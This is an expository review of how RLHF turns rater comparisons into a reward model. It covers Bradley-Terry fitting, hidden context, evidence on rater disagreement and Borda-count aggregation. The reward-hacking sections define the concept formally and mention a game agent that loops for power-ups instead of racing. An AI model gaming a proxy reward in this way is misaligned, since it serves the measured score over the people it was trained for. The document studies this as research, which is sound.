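# Rater disagreement and hidden context as a set of candidate true rewards

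## How human comparisons become a reward, and what it means to hack it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. It suits tasks where most people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write down what it is. For example, almost anyone can pick the better of two summaries, though few could define a good one. RLHF converts many such choices into a numerical score, called the reward, and then adjusts the system to earn more of it. Companies use RLHF to turn language models, which are first trained to predict text, into assistants.

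The people who make the choices are called raters (or annotators or labelers). Developers pool these choices to produce a single reward function. But raters disagree, and the data leaves out some of what influences their choices. This makes it hard to say what the true reward is, meaning the function by which the trained system should be judged. It also makes it hard to say what counts as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the reward it was trained on but badly on the true reward.

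Before the method was used on language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and took three to five seconds to choose between them. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach behaviours with no obvious formula, such as a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out the recipe that later systems typically follow.

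Raters still do this work. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid crowd workers, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) names preference data from reinforcement learning as part of the model's training corpus. Some developers now also get rewards from an AI judge that makes the comparisons, and for mathematics and code an automatic checker can often mark an answer right or wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) regard such checkers as a complement to human feedback because they do not directly capture tone, helpfulness or safety.

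### From comparisons to a reward

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. The training set of comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

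The next step is to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r. What connects that number to the raters' choices is an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking items from paired comparisons. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

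If the two rewards are equal, raters choose A half the time. A gap of 1.1 in A's favour means raters choose A about 75% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how often one beats the other.

Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 75 pick A. For any gap between the two rewards, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each rater's choice, averaged over the raters. At a gap of 0 the penalty is 0.69. At a gap of 3 it is 0.80, because the formula then gives a probability of only about 5% to the choice that 25 raters made. The penalty is lowest, at 0.56, when the gap is 1.10 and the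 formula predicts that 75% of raters will pick A. A real reward model is fitted to all the prompts at once, and because it is one network with shared parameters, it also produces rewards for responses that no rater has compared.

Comparisons can identify only differences between rewards, such as that 1.10, because adding 10 to every reward would leave every predicted choice unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. More awkwardly, the gap measures how lopsided the vote was and doesn't separately measure how strongly each rater felt. If all 100 raters slightly preferred A, the fitted gap would grow without limit unless the fitting procedure also penalised large rewards.

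This process produces the aggregate proxy, a single reward function learned from the pooled comparisons of many people and used in place of whatever the developers really want.

### Optimizing a policy against the reward

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training now changes the policy so that responses with high reward become more likely. Left to itself this tends to go wrong, since the reward model is only a rough fit and a policy that wanders far from familiar text can land on responses whose reward is too high by mistake. Developers therefore tie the policy to a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reward optimization. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, they look for the policy π that maximizes

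expected reward under π − τ × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π_ref. Ouyang and colleagues applied this penalty at every token (a word or word fragment) and used proximal policy optimization to improve the policy in small steps.

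If we ignore the limits of real networks, the exact solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy produces the two earlier answers, A and B, equally often, and the reward gap between them is 1.10. At τ = 1, the optimized policy gives A three times as often as B, which happens to match the vote. At τ = 0.25, the odds become 3 to the fourth power, or 81 to 1, so B appears in about one response in 80 even though a quarter of the raters preferred it.

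When the policy is only weakly tied to the reference policy, it thus almost always gives the majority's preferred answer, even if raters are split. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look minor in the fitted reward can become large in the policy. Dropping the reward model doesn't help. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but its derivation rests on the same Bradley-Terry assumption, and the policy's probabilities implicitly define a single reward.

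### Hidden context

So far r depends only on the prompt and the response, but people's choices also depend on other things. Ouyang and colleagues write that the instructions their contractors received, the fact that the job was paid, and the people who gave the instructions all influenced the preferences in their data. The reward model takes none of these as input.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call everything of this kind hidden context: information that affects a rater's judgment but is not an input to the learned reward. Their formal version is short. Ordinary preference learning supposes a utility u(a) for each response a. They replace it with u(a, z), where z is the hidden context and comes from some probability distribution over contexts. (A context may be the identity of the rater, the criterion the rater was applying,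 or even a passing lapse of judgment.) For a fixed z the choice between responses a and b is simple. Let O(a, b, z) equal 1 if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), 0 if it is smaller, and ½ if they tie. Nobody records z, however, so all that the comparisons can reveal about a and b is

p(a, b) = the average of O(a, b, z) over the distribution of z.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Let z be the user's income group, and suppose 80% of users are high-income. If all the high-income users would rather read about something else and all the low-income users want the information, "something else" wins 80% of comparisons. The fitted reward gap is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and optimization makes the chatbot mention the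 grant less.

Averaging removes the size of the stakes and the pattern of disagreement. A high-income student gains a slightly more relevant answer, while a low-income student may lose the advice that makes college affordable, and p(a, b) is 0.8 regardless. The pattern of disagreement is lost because a population of identical users who each chose "something else" four times in five would produce the same pooled comparisons of these two responses, and so the same reward model, as the divided population. The 20% would be a kind of noise among the identical users, but in the divided population it is a group of people with a different interest.

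We can't assume that all real disagreement is of the first kind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports significant disagreement even among raters who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent, especially when the two texts were similar. Ouyang and colleagues found that any two of their contractors agreed about 73% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much of the remaining 27% is wavering and how much is difference of view.

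### Hackable pairs of rewards

The standard stories of reward hacking are about proxies that somebody wrote badly. A boat in a racing game spins in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the course, because power-ups were what the designers had rewarded. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned such stories into a definition. Take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

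J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then increases one reward and decreases the other. If the set contains no two such policies, the pair of rewards is unhackable, meaning an increase in either reward never comes with a decrease in the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. The owner values every room equally, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1), one point per room. The owner might ask only for the attic and bedroom, a proxy reward of (1, 1, 0), or only for the attic, a proxy of (1, 0, 0).

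| Rooms cleaned | True reward (1, 1, 1) | Proxy (1, 1, 0) | Proxy (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable. If a robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 but its true reward falls from 2 to 1. This cannot happen with the proxy (1, 1, 0). Any gain in proxy reward is worth at least one point, and the robot can lose at most the one point for the kitchen in exchange, so its true reward may stay the same but cannot fall.

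So an incomplete proxy can be safe, but only by a small margin. In a second example from Skalse and colleagues, the proxy counts every room but ignores how much each one matters. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth the most, a proxy of one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it still ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (true value 3). Their rule of thumb is that a proxy may omit details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail it includes.

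Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict. It is symmetric, so it also counts behaviours with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. These are mostly harmless, since a robot that is learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. A pair of rewards can also be hackable even if no actual training run would find the bad policy. Hackability also depends heavily on which policies are available. Suppose the cleaning robot may act at random, and it cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. It earns 0.5 on the proxy (1, 1, 0) and 0.5 on the true reward, whereas a robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 and 1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the random one raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the previously safe proxy is now hackable. Language models do act at random in this sense, and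 over the set of all such policies Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more forgiving definition in 2024, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it. The definition applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is much closer to what people usually mean by "hacking", because it depends on whether optimization made things worse than they were at the start.

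Both definitions require someone to specify the true reward. This is easy for the cleaning robot because the house has one owner. In the college example, suppose R₁ is the aggregate proxy and the policies differ only in how often they mention the Pell Grant. If R₂ is a high-income user's reward, the pair is unhackable and every training step is a gain for that user. The same proxy and policy changes make the pair hackable when R₂ is a low-income user's reward, and every step is then a loss for that user.

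Standard practice avoids the choice by treating raters as interchangeable. Halpern and colleagues explain that, on this assumption, conflicting comparisons are noisy readings of one common truth, and fitting a reward is ordinary estimation. If raters actually want different things, the same calculation combines their preferences into a collective one by a rule that nobody explicitly chose. Liu and colleagues therefore think the main difficulty for statisticians is deciding, before any fitting, whether the target should be an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personal utility for each user or some robust combination. Until somebody decides, "the true reward" in the definition of hacking has no settled meaning for a model trained on pooled comparisons.

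## The view that disagreement is noise around one true reward

On this view, all raters are trying to report a single true reward, and they disagree because they make mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists human error, lapses of attention, fatigue and ambiguous tasks among the sources of noise. None of these suggests that raters want different things, and a large enough pool of raters should cancel them out. If each rater independently picks the better response 70% of the time, the majority of five raters is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right about 98% of the time.

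Even careless labeling doesn't change the ranking of responses if the share of random labels is the same for every pair. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a rater who either labels at random or is fully committed and follows an ideal preference probability. Suppose committed raters pick response A over B 90% of the time, but half of all labels are coin flips. A then wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of comparisons. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85, but A still has the higher reward.

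*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also provides direct evidence that better labelling removes some disagreement. In two comparisons, people working without AI tools matched gold-standard human labels 81% and 76% of the time, while a language model guided by human labels and retrieved examples matched them 93% and 84% of the time. Some of the people's mismatches were presumably mistakes, though the model may also have learned to copy the tastes of whoever set the standard.

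### When pooling recovers the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a result that supports this view and covers hidden context of any kind, including real differences between people. Write ū(a) for the average utility of response a over all hidden contexts, and ε(a) = u(a, z) − ū(a) for the deviation from that average in a particular context z. They make two assumptions:

- The deviations of different responses are independent of each other and all have the same probability distribution.
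- For any two responses a and b, the difference ε(a) − ε(b) is at most zero with probability exactly ½, and at most δ with probability greater than ½ for every positive δ, however small.

With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward then ranks a above b exactly when ū(a) is greater than ū(b). The second assumption is mild; both normal and uniform noise satisfy it. A rater who has a fixed utility for each response and adds fresh Gaussian error to each utility satisfies both assumptions.

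Response a beats response b whenever ε(b) − ε(a) is smaller than ū(a) − ū(b). Because all the deviations have the same distribution, a single function F converts the difference in average utility into a chance of winning for every pair of responses. F never decreases, so a response with a higher average does at least as well against every other response as one with a lower average, and it wins more than half of the direct comparisons between the two. The fitted reward therefore ranks it higher. The theorem guarantees only this order, not that the gaps between rewards match the gaps in average utility.

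This view relies on the assumption that the noise is the same for every response. Another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows what can happen when it is not. The possible responses are numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, response a is worth a to everybody. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth 2a in half of all contexts and nothing in the other half, so its average is still a. The response at 1 therefore has the highest average utility. But in half of all contexts it loses to the responses below 0.8, so its average win rate is only 55%, the same as that of the response at 0.45. The response just below 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons. When they fitted a reward to such data, it closely followed the win rates and departed from the average utilities.

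The Pell Grant example from the previous section fails for a similar reason, because opinions about the grant information vary greatly with income while opinions about the alternative hardly vary. A shared taste can also break the assumption of independence: if some raters like long answers, their deviations are positive for all the long responses at once. The ranking may still be correct when these assumptions are violated, but it is no longer guaranteed to be. The noise view therefore requires most disagreement to behave like independent mistakes of equal size, not just that raters make mistakes.

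### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual judgments behind two datasets, previously public only in aggregated form, to find out what disagreement consists of. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, choosing one or calling a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement items that the standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

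They counted a pair as diverging if its raters disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

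The researchers then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
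| Complexity, or assumed expertise | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

The largest category is verbosity. For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. It is hard to call either preference a mistake. The last category fits the noise view best. In these cases, a response contains a false statement or some other fault, which one rater may notice and another may miss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most of the disagreement and rater error much less.

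This is good evidence about what raters disagree about, but weaker evidence about whether their disagreements are stable. The researchers inferred the causes from the text of the responses. When three of them labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes was only moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The taxonomy also can't distinguish a rater who always likes short answers from one who just wanted a short answer that afternoon.

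### Confident scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues next trained ordinary reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out examples to see how they score such pairs. One model learned from aggregated labels to predict helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie. The average difference was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on those with significant preferences in both directions. The model thus scored sharply divided pairs more like agreed ones than like ties.

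Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's made a Bradley-Terry model less confident on MultiPref. The average probability it gave to its favoured response on agreed pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the change didn't help the model distinguish diverging pairs from agreed ones. Across all the single-reward models in the study, a randomly chosen diverging pair had a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair only 40% to 49% of the time. This is slightly worse than guessing, so a small gap was not a useful warning of disagreement. The study also trained models that predict a spread of rewards, and these did better. An AI judge named a winner on MultiPref about as often in diverging pairs (73.8%) as in agreed ones (73.1%).

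These confident scores are desirable if disagreement is noise, because the model has then found the better response despite the raters' errors. But if raters disagree because their tastes differ, the scores show a clear preference where the raters were divided.

### Splits that are not quite opposed

A defender of the noise view can point out that raters often disagree without wanting opposite things. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one rater who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two raters both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. This suggests that many disagreements are about whether a difference is worth mentioning. But excluding the unusual rater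 raises measured agreement whether that person was careless or had different tastes.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice by asking 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three responses to a prompt and give a brief written reason. Three participants judged the responses to each prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority. Their example of two answers that can both be right is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

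The figure of 85 is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 81% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses, and the actual share was 79%. The count therefore mainly shows that people often find several responses good enough, and the evidence for different cultural or historical viewpoints has to come from the written reasons. The count also suggests that some apparent conflict arises when people must choose between two acceptable responses, since they may choose on very slight grounds and easily differ.

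Agreement also depends on the subject. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but only 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. This pattern fits the idea that taste adds disagreement on top of error, although pairs about the arts may also just be harder to judge. The experts often disagreed even in law, where there is more to check, and the noise view could explain that disagreement.

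### Judgments that change when the same person answers again

The best recent evidence that disagreement is noise comes from people whose own answers are inconsistent. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people should ask whether recorded answers are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. They draw on survey research by Philip Converse, who showed in 1964 that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave barely related answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations stand out.

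The researchers looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used data from PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to measure how similar the texts were, and called two ratings by the same person inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 matched pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

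One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In all, PRISM contained 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures and one as a real but unsettled view.

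The overall rates are less certain than these cases. Several of the matched prompts in PluriHarms differed in ways that could justify different ratings, such as a request for more graphic detail. On the three prompt pairs that differed only in wording, about 29% of the paired ratings were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 points apart. For PRISM, the inconsistency rate is about 55% in an appendix that uses a much wider pool of pairs, so the headline figure depends heavily on what counts as a repeat. The researchers selected the 44 identical pairs because the ratings differed, so those pairs can't be used to estimate how often people give the same answer twice.

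If much of the instability is real, it would support the claim that raters' disagreements are often not lasting conflicts of interest. But it would also undermine the claim that pooling cancels the errors, because errors that lean in one direction do not average out, however many raters there are. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged content to be about 13 points out of 100 more harmful than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

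That last result needs some caution too. Its measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. A careful rater who separates mild requests from severe ones on the same theme would also score as inconsistent. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the less consistent half of raters changed the majority verdict on 11 prompts, while using only the more consistent half changed it on 17. Some verdicts were evidently close enough to change under either selection.

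### Clusters in repeated ratings

If raters were all reporting one true score with a little noise, their ratings of a response should bunch around that score. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined the individual ratings in the same two datasets and found that they often did not. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings spanned at least two points on a five-point scale for 43% of responses, fell into separated clusters for 28%, and included both low and high scores for 24%. In MultiPref, raters took opposite sides on 46% of pairs, and 37% showed separated clusters. By contrast, when raters judged harmlessness, they agreed completely on 87% of examples. Wang and colleagues take this agreement to mean that the clusters are not just a product of the rating format.

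Groups with different tastes would produce clusters of ratings, but samples of only three to five ratings often have gaps by chance. Suppose a response has a true score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and each of three raters independently gives it a 2 with probability 50%, a 1 or a 3 with probability 20% each, and a 0 or a 4 with probability 5% each. Although these raters don't differ in taste, their ratings will span at least two points 42% of the time and leave an unused score between two used ones 24% of the time. These figures are close to those for HelpSteer2.

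The dataset's ratings for correctness also suggest this. They fell into separated clusters 28% of the time, almost exactly as often as the ratings for helpfulness, although correctness should depend much less on taste. Raters may agree about harmlessness simply because most of the responses are obviously harmless. So the clusters are compatible with stable differences between groups, but they don't rule out ordinary error.

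### How to tell error from stable difference

More raters per item would help, but asking the same rater again is more informative, because stable differences between people make them agree with themselves more often than with each other. The previous section described two populations with the same pooled comparisons. In one, the users are identical and each chooses one option 80% of the time. In the other, 80% of users always choose that option and 20% never do. Two people drawn at random from either population will agree 68% of the time. But if each person answers the question twice, the identical users will agree with themselves only 68% of the time, while people in the divided population will do so every time.

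*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 74% when they had originally called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The overall rate happens to match the agreement expected from the identical users, either between two of them or between one user's repeated answers. It is also close to the agreement between different raters in some of the studies above, which is a reason to hesitate before reading all disagreement as a conflict of values. But the sample is tiny, and each person judged responses to their own queries, so the study can't compare self-agreement with agreement between people on the same items.

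Such tests are cheap enough to run routinely. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. For a job of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They note that the more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items these tests need.

The other test is to predict a rater's later choices from earlier ones. If disagreement is only noise, knowing who the rater is should add nothing to a model of the pooled data. PRISM makes this test possible because it records who made each judgment. *PEBS* (2026) trained a pooled reward model on PRISM that correctly predicted 64% of the choices of people outside its training data. The other 36% could be due to the model's own errors, inconsistency within raters, or stable differences between them,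 and only a model that also uses each person's history can start to separate these causes. The paper that reports the experts' 71.4% agreement treats that figure as a practical upper bound for any model trained on those labels, but if the experts differ in stable ways, a model given each expert's identity could do better.

*PRISM-X* (2026) trained models on PRISM both with pooled ratings and with a learned representation of each user. Personalised training worked better than describing the user in the prompt. This is some evidence that past ratings contain personal information, but training on anybody's ratings may have helped. A fair test has to compare the personalised model with the pooled one on new choices by the same people. It should also use choices between responses rather than raw scores, since a person who rates everything highly is predictable without having unusual preferences.

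Even a predictable pattern of ratings needs interpretation. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses people's past choices to estimate how attentive they are, assuming that attentive users will favour the stronger of two models more often. A user who reliably prefers the weaker model's style would look inattentive by this measure. Raters can also misunderstand the task in a consistent way. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will be easy to predict and can pass a repeat test, yet their values may not differ. One can test this by clarifying the instructions and seeing whether the disagreement goes away.

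## The view that the true reward is the population's average

Some disagreement remains even when raters answer twice and the instructions are clear, because people want different things. On this view, each response still has a single true reward, its average utility ū(a), which is the mean of what the response is worth to each person in the population. For a model trained on pooled comparisons, hacking then means a change of policy that raises the aggregate proxy but lowers average utility.

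A rater can therefore lose at every step of training without any hacking, if other people gain more in total. The policy can also hack the proxy while most raters gain, if the rest lose enough to bring the average down.

### The case for an average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call high average utility a minimal requirement for a model that serves people with diverse preferences. Ordinary training fits the reward of what they call a "mythical" representative user, and pleasing this user might do little for real users. An average counts every user once, but users with more at stake affect it more.

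*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses two examples to show why the stakes matter. One improvement removes an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved response in both cases, so the choice frequencies are the same. A developer who has to trade one improvement against the other needs to know how much each is worth, which choice frequencies don't measure.

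A mathematical argument for this view starts from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person, and the AI system acting for them all, ranks uncertain outcomes as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Suppose also that the system is indifferent between two options whenever everybody is. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticizes preference aggregation, calls the theorem the usual technical argument for it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses the theorem to justify average utility in particular. The theorem does not determine the weights, so equal weights require the further premise that nobody counts for more than anybody else.

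An average also yields one consistent ranking to optimize. Majority voting may not, because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem extends this problem to all voting procedures that meet a few basic conditions of efficiency and fairness. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1977 that traces Arrow's result to the assumption that utilities only rank options and can't be compared between people. Averaging utilities becomes possible if they can be compared.

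In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) also argue that a good standard should rank responses the same way when all of one person's rewards shift by the same amount, because choices reveal only differences between that person's rewards. Suppose response x is worth 1 to Ann and 5 to Ben, and response y is worth 3 to Ann and 2 to Ben. A rule that maximizes the utility of the worst-off person picks y. If we add 10 to both of Ann's values, the same rule picks x, though neither person would choose differently. Maximizing the average picks x both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards, plus a constant, meet this requirement.

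### What averaging requires

That argument covers shifts but not changes of scale. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) objects that doubling one person's reward function can change which policy has the highest total, even though that person's best policy stays the same. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine how much each person's utilities should count.

Shirali and colleagues put raters on a common scale by assuming that everyone's choices follow the same curve, such as the Bradley-Terry formula. One unit of reward then means the same change in the odds of a choice for every rater. But they are then inferring how strong a preference is from how consistently the rater chooses. A careful rater with mild preferences would look like a careless one with strong preferences, so the average would give the careful rater's preferences too much weight relative to the careless rater's.

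Averaging also ignores how utility is spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half of the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but somebody who cares about equality would prefer the first. A rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them would also rank it higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. If a fifth of users would be delighted to get every answer in rhyme and everyone else would find it mildly annoying, rhyme may even have the higher average.

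### Ordinary training ranks responses by Borda count

Even a developer who accepts these costs will not get average utility from the usual procedure. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by a different quantity, the Borda count. For a set of N possible responses, it is

BC(a) = (1/N) × the sum of p(a, b) over all responses b,

where p(a, b) is the share of comparisons that a wins against b, and a response ties with itself. The Borda count is thus a response's average win rate. It takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century. The theorem is that the learned reward of a is higher than that of b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b).

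The proof rests on what happens at the best fit. If the formula predicted too few wins for a response, raising its reward would improve the fit, and if it predicted too many, lowering the reward would. At the optimum, each response's predicted average win rate must therefore equal its actual one:

the average over b of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = BC(a).

The left side rises with r(a), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 method for scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking also holds when the fitting procedure penalises large rewards.

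The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs that the developer draws uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for each response. Real reward models don't meet the last condition because they use the same parameters to score every response. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for rewards that are linear in fixed features of the text. In some cases, the fitted reward ranks one response above another even though every rater prefers the other. Borda count is therefore what ordinary training produces under ideal conditions, and the result in practice can be worse.

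### Percentiles in place of utilities

A second identity from Siththaranjan and colleagues explains how Borda count differs from an average of utilities. For a rater z, let F_z(x) be the fraction of all responses that are worth less than x to that rater, counting ties as half. Then

BC(a) = the average over raters of F_z(u(a, z)), whereas ū(a) = the average over raters of u(a, z).

Borda count converts each rater's utility for a response into a percentile among the possible responses, then averages the percentiles across raters. If a rater's utilities are normally distributed, moving a response from the mean to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile from 50 to 84. Moving it from two standard deviations above the mean to three adds the same utility but only about 2 percentile points. The percentile cannot exceed 100, however strongly the rater prefers the response.

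The chatbot for college applicants shows what this can do. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that seeing information about the Pell Grant costs each high-income user, 80% of the total, 1 unit of utility compared with seeing something else. Each of the remaining 20% gains 10 units. The average change is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2,

so by the average standard the chatbot should mention the grant. But only 20% of comparisons favour doing so. With just these two responses, each rater's favourite is at the 75th percentile and the other at the 25th, because each response ties with itself. The Borda count of the grant information is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35, against 0.65 for the alternative, and the learned reward ranks it lower. If the low-income students gained 1,000 units instead of 10, all of these counts would be the same.

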